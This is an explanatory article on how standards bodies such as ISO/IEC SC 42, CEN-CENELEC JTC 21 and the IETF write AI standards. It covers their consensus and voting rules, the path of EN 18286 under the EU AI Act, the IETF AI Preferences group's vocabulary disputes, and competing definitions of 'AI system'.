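# How open standards bodies have shaped and limited the rules for AI

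## What standards bodies are and what kinds of AI standard they write

A standards body is an organisation whose committees draft and approve standards, which are documents that set out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. Two other bodies are organised differently. IEEE SA is the standards association of a professional society of engineers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical protocols of the internet. None of these bodies can fine a company for ignoring its standards, but governments and companies use them. Their committees have written definitions of AI terms, procedures for managing AI inside an organisation and advice on AI ethics. In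 October 2026, one of their documents gained legal effect under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

### The definition

A 2004 guide from ISO and IEC defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Its purpose is to achieve the best possible order in a given context. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts the same definition for its interviews with 50 AI standards experts.

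Consensus here means general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of those concerned. A text can therefore pass without unanimous support.

Standards bodies get their recognition from governments and, in trade matters, from the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though with broad exceptions. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international, including transparency, openness and consensus. ISO/IEC (2026), the current rulebook for those two bodies' committees, opens with these principles.

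A standard is meant for repeated use, unlike a contract or a judgment on one product. It is intended for any organisation with the same problem, whatever its size. Because the definition covers guidelines as well as rules, a standard need not contain any obligations.

Some scholars define standards more broadly. Roberts and Ziosi cite Büthe and Mattli, who count any rules from expert bodies that prescribe, in law or in fact, the quality or performance of a practice or product. That would include the output of business consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and engineering consortia such as MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks. The narrow definition excludes this output, but companies choosing what to follow see both it and formal standards among their options. Several experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed gave this overlap as one reason few companies adopt formal AI standards.

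### Why these bodies took up AI

Standards bodies grew out of engineers' committees, which fixed units and dimensions so that parts from different makers would fit together. The IEC dates from 1906 and ISO from 1947. The decisive change for AI came in 1987, when ISO published ISO 9001, which covers how a company manages quality, not how its products perform. ISO followed it with a standard on environmental management in 1996 and guidance on social responsibility in 2010. ISO's handbook for committee members (ISO, 2016) lists the things it standardises, from products and materials to "managerial and organizational practice". So when companies and governments began to ask for rules on AI, these bodies already had a format for standards on how organisations should act.

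Standards bodies have had less need to write compatibility standards for AI. AI "is not like a rail gauge", as Roberts and Ziosi put it, since one company's model rarely has to work with another's. Most of the effort has gone into making AI safer and more ethical, and into helping companies satisfy several countries' rules at once. Manufacturers adopt a common plug because it helps them sell more appliances, but they usually adopt a standard that protects other people from them only under pressure from the law or customers, or out of fear for their reputation.

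### Who belongs, and who pays

The members of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are countries, each represented by a national body such as ANSI for the United States, DIN for Germany, AFNOR for France or BSI for Britain. For each ISO committee, a member can choose to participate with a vote or observe without one. CEN and CENELEC bring together the national bodies of 34 European countries, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. These include countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye.

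A person who wants to help write one of these standards goes through the national body, which typically charges a fee for a seat on its own committee and can then appoint the person as an expert. EU law also entitles a few organisations that represent consumers, small firms, workers and environmental interests to take part without joining a national committee.

Members of an ISO working group are supposed to act as independent experts rather than national delegates. In Europe, according to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), a code of conduct obliges experts to "work for the net benefit of the European community", even against the wishes of whoever pays their salary, travel and fees. But countries cast the votes, so the same person may draft a clause as an individual and later help a national committee decide how to vote on it.

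Depending on the project, IEEE SA gives one vote to each person or one to each organisation. The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a group's mailing list and argue, but only in their own name, and the chair judges when the group has reached what the IETF calls rough consensus.

"Open" therefore means different things at different bodies. Outsiders can read the IETF's drafts and discussions online for free. At CEN and CENELEC, anyone may apply to join through a national body, but experts may not reveal working drafts or what colleagues said about them, and the finished text usually costs money. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, called on the European Commission, the EU's executive, to get more transparency from the bodies that write the EU's AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of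 EU standards for AI*, 2026).

"Volunteer" also needs explaining, because it means only that the standards body does not pay the experts. Most experts' employers cover their working hours, flights and fees, and this is true at IEEE SA and the IETF too. Public money fills some of the gap. StandICT.eu, an EU fellowship scheme, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. That averages about €8,000 each, which is enough for travel and some weeks of work but does not replace a salary.

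### SC 42 and JTC 21

SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly, is one of the two committees that matter most for AI. It dates from 2017, and its task is to write general AI standards and to advise other committees that cover products which have begun to contain AI. ISO lists ANSI as its secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. In December 2020 ISO counted six published standards from SC 42. By July 2026 there were 44, with 48 more in preparation, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official quality portal.

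CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the European committee, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and almost two years before it formally asked for any standards. The Danish national body provides the secretariat. By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35. According to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* catalogue page, its remit is to consider adopting what SC 42 and others have written and to "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values".

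### One document from request to publication

Both committees follow much the same process. ISO (2020) divides it into six stages: proposal, preparation, committee, enquiry, approval and publication. The committee stage is optional. Under the 2026 rules, as JISC/JSA (2026) explain them, national bodies normally have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal and six weeks to vote on the final draft. The work between those two votes takes years. When a European standard is meant to support a law, the Commission adds one step at the start and another at the end. EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, has now completed all of these steps.

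In May 2023, the Commission issued a standardisation request, which formally asked the European bodies to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. SC 42 published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, the same year. The Commission still asked for a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

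The JTC 21 working group "Operational aspects" wrote the drafts. StandICT.eu's page on the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists one of the scheme's fellows, from Germany, as a convenor. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, experts from the consumer organisation ANEC took part from the beginning.

The text went out to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh's *prEN 18286* entry. At this stage, national bodies collect comments in their own countries and submit them. The comments often contradict each other, and the working group either looks for a compromise or rejects a comment, at the risk that the country behind it later votes against the standard. The draft, which iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page reproduces in part, ran to about 55 pages. One annex maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and another to the AI Act. Unlike in ordinary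 engineering usage, "quality" in this draft means compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers.

The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July. Members of CEN and CENELEC must then adopt each European standard as a national one without changing it. Britain published its version, BS EN 18286, on 23 July. DIN (2026) sells the German edition, dated September, from €149.80.

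The last step was for the Commission to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the bodies adopt at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once cited, it carries a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities and courts presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The authorities have the burden of showing otherwise. The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026. Publishers' announcements can obscure whether a standard has this legal effect yet. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) credited EN 18286 with presumption of conformity in July, almost three months early.

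The standard took about three years and five months to go from request to citation, against an original deadline of April 2025. It was the quickest in the request, and the others were still in development as of 21 October 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The boards of CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed them up a year earlier. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of the measures, a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts.

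### Borrowing international texts

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 itself, but European committees often prefer to use a text from ISO or IEC. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between IEC and CENELEC govern how they do this. One side can lead the drafting while both hold their enquiry and vote in parallel, so that a single text becomes an international and a European standard at the same time. The European side can also ask its members to adopt a finished international standard unchanged.

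A European standard's number usually shows where it originated, with "ISO/IEC" marking an international text. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith contrasts the "home-grown" quality standard, prEN 18286, with prEN ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on AI system logs that was on the European track at the same time. JTC 21's catalogue also contains SC 42's guidance on AI risk and SC 42's specification on treating unwanted bias.

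Adopting international standards saves work, spares companies from following two texts on one subject and helps Europe comply with WTO rules. But SC 42 writes standards for the whole world and has no duty to match EU law. Where its standards diverge from EU law, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, Europe has to write its own standards.

### Four kinds of AI standard

The titles in the catalogues sound alike, and the documents do quite different jobs.

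| Kind | Example | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Definitions of AI concepts and terms, including bias and fairness |
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements for how an organisation sets policy on AI, assigns duties, checks itself and improves |
| Guidance | ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Advice on managing AI risks, which each organisation adapts to its own case |
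| Test or measurement method | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Ways to assess how robust a neural network is |

The main practical difference between these kinds of standard is whether an outsider can check compliance. An auditor can check a company against the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO doesn't certify companies but leaves that to separate firms, for which SC 42 has written another standard. Guidance and vocabulary standards set no requirements that a company could pass or fail, though other standards, and sometimes laws, depend on the vocabulary's definitions.

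Measurement standards for AI contain few hard numbers. One document in the ISO/IEC 24029 series is a technical report that gives background on existing methods and sets no pass mark. Pouget and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, where a standard can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can test for it. They think similar limits are unlikely for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, for which the AI Act sets detailed requirements. The field is too varied and experience with it too short, so the standards will rely on expert judgement.

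Counts of published standards need some care because they can combine different types of document. The Luxembourg data sheet includes technical specifications and technical reports among SC 42's published standards, but the ISO/IEC rulebook classifies both separately from International Standards. A survey of methods therefore counts the same as a set of auditable requirements.

### What is not a standard

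Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary until someone with authority makes it mandatory, as when a legislature writes it into a statute or a customer requires it in a contract. Even a harmonised standard is optional. The provider of a high-risk AI system may ignore EN 18286 and work out for itself what the AI Act requires, but it then goes without the presumption of conformity. Company policies, such as the safety frameworks that AI developers publish about their own most advanced models, differ from standards because a single firm can write and change them without anyone else's agreement.

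Government frameworks are harder to classify, and the hardest case is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after 18 months of workshops and public drafts, on which more than 240 organisations sent formal comments. The framework is voluntary and covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 23894. But NIST staff decided which comments to adopt, and nobody outside the agency had a vote. The framework therefore does not meet the consensus requirement in the ISO and IEC definition, though it would meet Büthe and Mattli's wider one.

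In the EU, CEN and CENELEC, which are bodies under private law, write the standards, and the Commission decides whether to endorse the finished text. In a letter of January 2025, the European Commission (2025) disclaimed responsibility for both what the two bodies write and how they write it. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings and point out problems early, but they do not draft.

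## What counts as consensus, and what it does to a text

All the bodies described so far claim to work by consensus, but they establish it differently. Most seek agreement during drafting and then hold a ballot, each with its own approval thresholds, while the IETF relies on the judgement of a group's chairs. The same range of opinion could therefore be enough to approve a standard at one body but not at another.

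### The formal definition

The 2004 guide from ISO and IEC says consensus requires that no important group sustain its opposition on substantial issues, and that the committee has tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

This wording gives committee leaders a good deal of discretion. An objection raised once and then dropped is not sustained, and a complaint about style is probably not substantial. The number of objectors matters less than who they are. If the only three hospital experts on a committee of forty kept opposing a clause on medical records, the chair could hardly report consensus.

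### Counting votes

ISO also puts the draft to a vote by countries. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The two tests use different totals because countries that do not participate in the committee can also vote at this stage. ISO does not count abstentions or negative votes that come without technical reasons.

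Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and no other country takes part. Support is 70%, above the required two-thirds, but opposition is 30%, above the permitted quarter, so the draft fails. If two of the nine had abstained, or had given no technical reasons for their votes, ISO would have counted 7 votes against out of 28. That is exactly a quarter, so the draft would have passed.

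When only participating members vote, the limit on opposition is always the harder test, because a draft with at most a quarter against it has at least three-quarters in favour. The two-thirds test matters when countries that did not take part in the work also vote, because their votes count towards the limit on opposition but not towards the two-thirds. Suppose the participating members vote 18 to 10 in favour and another 14 countries all vote yes. Opposition falls to 10 votes out of 42, or 24%, but only 64% of the participating members support the draft, so it fails.

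IEEE SA forms a ballot group for each draft. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must vote yes, so a 21 to 9 vote would fail there too. The committee must respond to comments that accompany negative votes. It sends unresolved comments back to the whole group, whose members may then change their votes.

For a vote to pass at CEN and CENELEC, at least 55% of the national members voting must be in favour, and their countries must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A vote of 21 to 9 would meet the first requirement but would fail the second if the nine countries against held more than 35% of that population.

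### Rough consensus

The IETF could not easily hold a vote, because it has no members and therefore no list of voters. Under its 1998 working-group rules, RFC 2418, 51% support does not count as rough consensus and 99% is better than rough, but the rules set no threshold in between. They also retain an older principle that the group's "dominant view" should prevail, though a chair must not judge dominance by how loudly or how often people speak.

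*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick 2014) says that a chair should judge consensus by whether the group has addressed each technical objection, not by the percentage of people in favour. The group must consider each objection properly and give a reasoned answer, but it need not accommodate the objection by changing the text. For example, someone may argue that a rival protocol is more elegant, and the others may agree but prefer the one they have already tested. If the chair finds that they have weighed the point, the work can go ahead despite the objection, though the objector can appeal.

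A chair who asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites people to say what they would have preferred. Resnick recommends asking instead whether anyone cannot live with choice A, and why, since this separates matters of taste from real faults.

Humming is part of the same approach. At a meeting, the chair may ask supporters of each option to hum, and listens for which option has more support. A show of hands would give the same information but suggest that the number of people formally matters. The hum should only help the chair decide where to start the discussion. Resnick admits that the method is crude, because some people hum louder than others and the order of the questions can change the result. Final decisions belong on the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can object.

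In one of Resnick's two cases, about a hundred participants support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. Because nobody addresses this technical problem, there is no consensus, however many people write in to say that the document is ready.

In the opposite case, about half a dozen experts do the work in a small group. One wants a new algorithm that suits his company's hardware, and the others explain why they prefer a well-understood one. The chair finds rough consensus for keeping the well-understood algorithm. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, who all write to the list to support the new one. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. According to Resnick, the chair may still declare rough consensus, with five people for and a hundred against, because the group has already answered the only argument the hundred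 have made. He says this is probably the hardest decision a chair could face.

RFC 7282 is informational and does not change the IETF's rules, so chairs can still choose between looking for the dominant view and working through a list of objections. A 2013 review of Resnick's draft of the RFC objected that it was presented as a clarification but offered "fundamental enhancements" to existing practice.

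Weighing arguments instead of counting supporters protects a group from people recruited to back one side, but the group has to spend time answering each new argument, and that burden is growing. *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham's slides for the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, describes groups "flooded with AI-generated drafts" and participants who use AI to write very long messages.

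### The AI Preferences working group

Mark Nottingham also co-chairs, with Suresh Krishnan, the IETF group that has had the most trouble agreeing on a text about AI. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, where they may go. The file covers access to a page, not what happens to the content afterwards. In January 2025 the IETF created this group, AI Preferences, to fill that gap. According to the group's history in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, it had until the end of August 2025 to deliver two documents, a vocabulary of uses that a site could allow or disallow and a way to attach those choices to content.

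By July 2025 the draft vocabulary had one broad category, automated processing, and four within it: AI training, generative AI training, search and "AI use". "AI use", which became the main point of dispute, meant feeding content to an already trained model, as when a chatbot fetches a web page to answer a question. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) is detailed but not neutral, since Paul Keller of Open Future co-edits the vocabulary.

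Supporters of the category said that publishers want to control this kind of use and expect to build businesses on it. Opponents replied that, as AI spreads through ordinary software, the category would cover almost anything a person does with a web page, including using accessibility tools. They said it would also give site owners a say over uses that copyright law has never let them control. The preferences were voluntary, but this did not reassure opponents because a legislature could later make them binding.

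The chairs confirmed that the group's charter covered AI use. The editors added text on when a recipient could justifiably ignore a preference, for example for research or accessibility, but this did not reduce the opposition. On 8 August the chairs told the editors to remove the category "for now", because they found it difficult to see a path to consensus "in the foreseeable future". Open Future thought this made sense, but saw a risk that a vocabulary without the category would fail at one of its main purposes.

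The chairs believed the rest was nearly settled, and on 4 September they opened a last call, a two-week period for final objections. Eric Rescorla, a veteran internet security engineer, sent a long objection. He argued that the categories depended on how today's AI works. A developer could train a model on a small part of its collection and have the model look up the rest whenever it answered a question. The model would still use websites' content to produce new text, but most of that use would fall outside "AI training". Rescorla proposed sorting uses by their result instead, separating services that send people to the original page, as search does, from those that produce a substitute for it. He also pointed out that "automated processing" would cover every crawler, since even finding the links on a page is automated.

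In a reply on the mailing list (2025), Nottingham split the message into eight issues for the group to track, including the definition of AI and the breadth of the training category. This gave the group a list of open problems to work through, which is close to what Resnick recommends.

The last call failed. In slides for a meeting in Zürich that began on 30 September, IETF's *AI Preferences* (2025), the chairs wrote that many people had joined since the spring and that they had not realised how strong the disagreements were. They thought agreement on AI training was still possible, but found "little consensus" on AI use or the umbrella category. The editors' slides for the next meeting explained that the umbrella category was attractive because it would cover uses nobody had thought of, which was also why its opponents feared it.

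The Zürich meeting led to a new proposal along the lines Rescorla had suggested. In IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the chairs compared a preference about AI to one about the Python programming language, since both concern a tool rather than its use. The new categories were the production of foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), AI output and search.

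These did not last long either. At the November meeting in Montreal, according to the IETF's minutes, one participant had read the definition of AI output 30 times without understanding it. Others objected to making search a subcategory of AI output, because many sites want to allow search and refuse the rest. The other editor, Martin Thomson of Mozilla, accepted that point at the meeting. The 1 December draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) dropped AI output and kept only foundation models and search. By March 2026, the IETF's minutes show, the chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product".

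Majority support at a meeting does not always determine what a draft says, as a three-day meeting in April 2026 shows. According to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), 75% of those polled wanted to drop the rule that search results may show only "verbatim" excerpts, so that search engines could translate them or read them aloud. A strong majority also wanted the training category to cover AI models in general, not only generative ones. The chairs treated both results as preliminary, pending confirmation on the mailing list. The August draft by Keller and Thomson (2026) dropped "verbatim" but limited the training category to models used to generate content. The new wording depends on how people use a model, not on what its makers designed it for. That may address a concern raised in April that a developer could train a model for some other purpose and then use it to generate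 text.

The August draft has two categories, AI model training and search, and opens with a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The group had already postponed its deadline by a year, to August 2026, and it missed the new one too. The IETF's mailing-list archive shows another draft on 14 September, an online meeting in October and preparations for a session in San Francisco in November. The group had still not published a standard on 6 November, when Nottingham asked members about a further meeting in February 2027.

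The rules would have let the chairs overrule objections that the group had answered. The chairs held back because many of the objections had no good answer yet, and some had persuaded the editors. But publishers still want a category for AI use. In April, several reported that AI systems which look up pages were replacing the search traffic they depend on.

### Publishing without the last vote

The IETF can let a deadline pass, but JTC 21 was writing standards for a law that set deadlines, and it was running late. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote. National bodies also vote at the enquiry, so a text would still need their support once, but they would lose the second vote, which they cast after seeing how the committee handled their comments. CEN-CENELEC said JTC 21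 would address those comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start immediately after publication.

The boards wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026 and called the measure exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, the interest groups that EU law entitles to take part. The Commission also approved the measure. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), Commission officials told JTC 21 in November that a shortage of technical experts had caused much of the delay. They also promised to check each draft against the law before its enquiry, which should catch some problems earlier.

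There is a reasonable case for the shortcut. Companies that must comply with the AI Act may prefer an imperfect standard now to a better one in two years, and a national body that finds a draft unacceptable can still vote against it at the enquiry.

The shortcut is difficult for people inside the committees because many comments come from countries that broadly support a draft but want to fix parts of it. Normally such a country can vote yes, see whether the committee makes the changes, and vote no later if it does not. With the shortcut, it must either block the text or accept faults it has already found. The amount of unresolved criticism can be large. ETUC reported that the working group on risk management was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and its draft had not yet reached its enquiry.

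Outsiders have more to lose because the enquiry is their main chance to influence a text. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body. If their comments wait for a second edition, companies will already have built their procedures around the first and will have a reason to resist changes. The formal definition of consensus requires a committee to try to reconcile conflicting views, but the shortcut lets it put off part of that work until the standard is in use.

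EN 18286, the quality management standard, does not seem to have taken this route. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and according to iTeh's catalogue entry, a formal approval vote closed 20 weeks later, on 11 June. The entry gives no vote totals, so it does not show how much opposition remained. The timetable that JTC 21 received in November 2025 also included meetings to resolve comments, though with strict time limits.

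### Does consensus make standards vague?

A common complaint about standards bodies is that consensus leads to vague texts that prescribe procedures instead of results. The argument has four steps:

1. A text cannot pass while an important group keeps opposing it.
2. Precise requirements attract more opposition than vague or procedural ones, because people can see in advance who will bear the cost.
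3. Committees deal with opposition mainly by softening or deleting whatever caused it.
4. The longer a committee negotiates, therefore, the vaguer and more procedural its text becomes.

The opening premise is roughly right for ISO, although an ISO ballot can pass with up to a quarter of votes against. It is less accurate for the IETF, where the chairs can proceed once the group has answered an objection.

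Whether precision attracts opposition depends on who is drafting the standard. A company that expects an audit may want some room for interpretation. If a standard set a maximum error rate for hiring software, some vendors would know at once that their product fails, so they have good reason to prefer a duty to have a process for measuring errors. But engineers who have to turn a text into software need to know what it means, and in the AI Preferences group much of the criticism was that terms were too vague or too broad. Rescorla attacked a definition of AI as a system "of sufficient complexity" because the test was entirely subjective. In April 2026 the group agreed to delete the word "large" from its description of the models it meant, since nobody could say how large a model had to be.

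The IETF's drafts support the claim that committees delete what they cannot agree on. AI use, AI output and the umbrella category all disappeared, as did the list of good reasons for ignoring a preference. In April one participant wanted to keep such a list because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise not dare to use their legal rights. Another thought that writing exceptions was not the group's job. The August draft by Keller and Thomson contains no list and leaves it to recipients whether to follow a preference at all. In this case, negotiation mostly narrowed what the standard covers compared with the original plan, but the definition of training is more exact than the one from December 2025.

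Resnick describes another way consensus can go wrong. Two factions may each drop their objections to the other's proposal so that both go into the document, leaving it with two unsolved problems. The resulting standard would be bloated rather than vague. Resnick considers such trades a failure to practise consensus properly, but he concedes that they happen at the IETF.

Factors other than consensus may also explain why AI standards are procedural. NIST's AI framework has no numerical pass marks, though it needed no outside vote. ISO was writing management standards decades before it began work on AI, and AI systems vary so much that hard limits are difficult to set. Finding out how much consensus adds would require comparing drafts from before and after the negotiations. Outsiders can do this with the IETF's public archive, but confidentiality rules at CEN and CENELEC make it very hard there.

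Defenders of consensus reply that a standard is useful only if people follow it. This argument is strong at the IETF, which cannot force anyone to follow its standards. A website's preference has no effect unless AI developers program their crawlers to read it and choose to respect it. Developers would ignore categories they thought unworkable, and publishers would look elsewhere if they thought the categories too weak. The chairs made a similar point in Zürich, writing that consensus requires "a level of support and acceptance of the outcomes" and is likely to take considerable time.

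Taking this long carries a risk, however. Two projects outside the IETF, RSL and Content Signals, already have a category for AI input, which covers much of what the working group removed in August 2025. If websites and developers adopt those categories first, the IETF may end up ratifying an outside definition or competing with it.

The reply is also less convincing for a standard like EN 18286. Companies have a legal reason to follow it whether or not they agree with the text, because following it gives them a presumption of conformity. Consensus is still useful because it brings in people who can spot mistakes and gives those affected a say. Both benefits depend on the committee dealing with their comments before it publishes the standard.

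## Shared vocabularies: who defined "AI system" first

The IETF's AI Preferences group argued for so long over a few terms because those terms would decide which uses site owners could refuse. SC 42 had the same problem on a larger scale, since dozens of its standards needed a consistent definition of AI. Its solution was a glossary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989. In about 60 pages, it defines terms, explains the main techniques and describes an AI system's life from first idea to retirement.

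ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, takes its basic terms from this glossary. An auditor deciding which of a company's programs to audit therefore starts from the glossary's definition of an AI system. A hospital can write the same definition into a purchase contract. If the contract requires test records for every AI system, a supplier doesn't have to provide them for a scheduling program that falls outside the definition.

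A law's definitions determine who has duties under it. According to Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), definitions carry over from laws into enforcement, and careless ones have unintended effects. The report argues that the wording of US statutes now matters more because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies' power to interpret unclear terms.

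### An update for generative AI

SC 42 published the glossary four months before ChatGPT appeared, and parts of it are now dated. It defines "general AI" as a system that handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance". Today's chatbots would qualify, although, according to a note in the glossary, people often use the term for systems that can do everything a human can.

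Work on an amendment began on 24 May 2024, according to DIN's *Information technology*, and JTC 21 is processing it in parallel as a European text. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), between 25 August and 17 November 2025. The draft adds entries for generative AI systems, foundation models, prompts and several kinds of neural network, and a short passage on AI alignment. It describes a large language model as having "a large number of parameters" but sets no threshold. The IETF group deleted "large" from its own text for that reason.

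Publication is scheduled for 17 March 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release. Another amendment, ISO/IEC's *Amendment 2* (2025), entered the work programme in October 2025. Neither the draft on generative AI nor the corrected edition of December 2025 changes the definition of "AI system". SIST, Slovenia's national standards body, reprints the corrected edition in *Information technology* (2026).

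### Six definitions

The oldest official definition compared here comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Their governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019 and revised its definition on 8 November 2023. The OECD calls its AI principles an intergovernmental standard, though governments, rather than a standards committee, approved them.

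| Text | Kind of system | Objectives | Inference | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | Machine-based | "human-defined" | Not mentioned | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Software that uses techniques listed in an annex | "human-defined" | Not mentioned | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Not mentioned |
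| ISO/IEC 22989, July 2022 | Engineered | "human-defined" | Not mentioned; the glossary has a separate entry | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | A note has "varying levels of automation" |
| NIST framework, January 2023 | Engineered or machine-based | "a given set of objectives" | Not mentioned | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, November 2023 | Machine-based | "explicit or implicit" | System "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Systems vary in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment |
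| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | Machine-based | "explicit or implicit" | As in the OECD's 2023 text | As in the OECD's 2023 text | "varying levels of autonomy"; may adapt after deployment |

The last two rows have nearly the same wording. The others look similar too, but SC 42's definition differs in ways that matter to anyone reading a law alongside a standard.

Autonomy is the clearest example of a term that SC 42's glossary and the AI Act use differently. In the glossary, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Very few products can do that, so the glossary's note on AI systems uses "automation", which means working without human intervention under specified conditions. The AI Act's introductory recitals explain autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which is close to what SC 42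 calls automation. An engineer who applied the glossary's meaning of autonomy to the Act could conclude that the Act covers almost nothing.

SC 42's definition is also partly circular. The glossary defines artificial intelligence as the research and development of AI systems, and a note to "AI system" adds that these systems can use techniques "related to artificial intelligence". The only other phrase that could separate AI from other software is "engineered system", but all software is engineered.

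### Tax rules, a regression and a chatbot

A tax office might use a program that looks up a person's income and applies the right rate, following rules that staff wrote entirely by hand. Read literally, the OECD's 2019 text, the NIST framework and the ISO glossary all cover this program, because people set its goal and it produces decisions. The Commission's 2021 proposal probably covered it too, since the annex listed "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". A Canadian government definition of automated decision systems, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* compares with the OECD's, would also cover it. The Canadian definition explicitly names rules-based systems because it defines systems by their job, which is to assist or replace human judgement.

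The recitals of the final AI Act, by contrast, exclude systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" but include systems that infer from knowledge encoded by experts. One example is MYCIN, a 1972 program that diagnosed blood samples using rules taken from doctors, as described in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024). The Commission's February 2025 guidelines mention early medical expert systems of this kind as AI. The difference between MYCIN and the tax program depends on the word "infers", and here again the ISO glossary would mislead a lawyer. It defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions and accepts a rule as a premise, so by that definition the tax program infers too.

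The OECD's 2023 revision is harder to apply to the tax program. The OECD counts knowledge-based approaches as AI, so MYCIN still qualifies, but a program that looks up a rate in a table may not infer anything in the revision's sense of the word.

A regression fitted to data is even harder to classify under the AI Act. A bank might use 5,000 past loans to calculate how strongly income and debt predict default, rather than setting those weights by hand. The 2021 proposal clearly covered this, because its annex named statistical approaches, and the ISO glossary lists regression among its examples of tasks. The bank's program also fits the OECD and NIST definitions, because it makes predictions. It seems to qualify under Article 3(1) too, because it infers from its input how to generate outputs.

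The Commission's guidelines nevertheless exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition, on the grounds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Banks have long scored borrowers with logistic regression, and the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. A bank could therefore argue that the guidelines exempt its logistic regression model from duties that apply to a competitor's neural network doing the same job. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations, points out that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

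All six definitions cover a chatbot that runs on a large language model, but the older ones fit it badly. Developers choose how to train such a model but don't specify all of its objectives. The OECD gave this as a reason for dropping "human-defined" in 2023. Its example was ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Someone reading the 2019 text, or ISO/IEC 22989 today, literally could dispute that these objectives are human-defined, though a good reply is that developers define them by choosing the training method.

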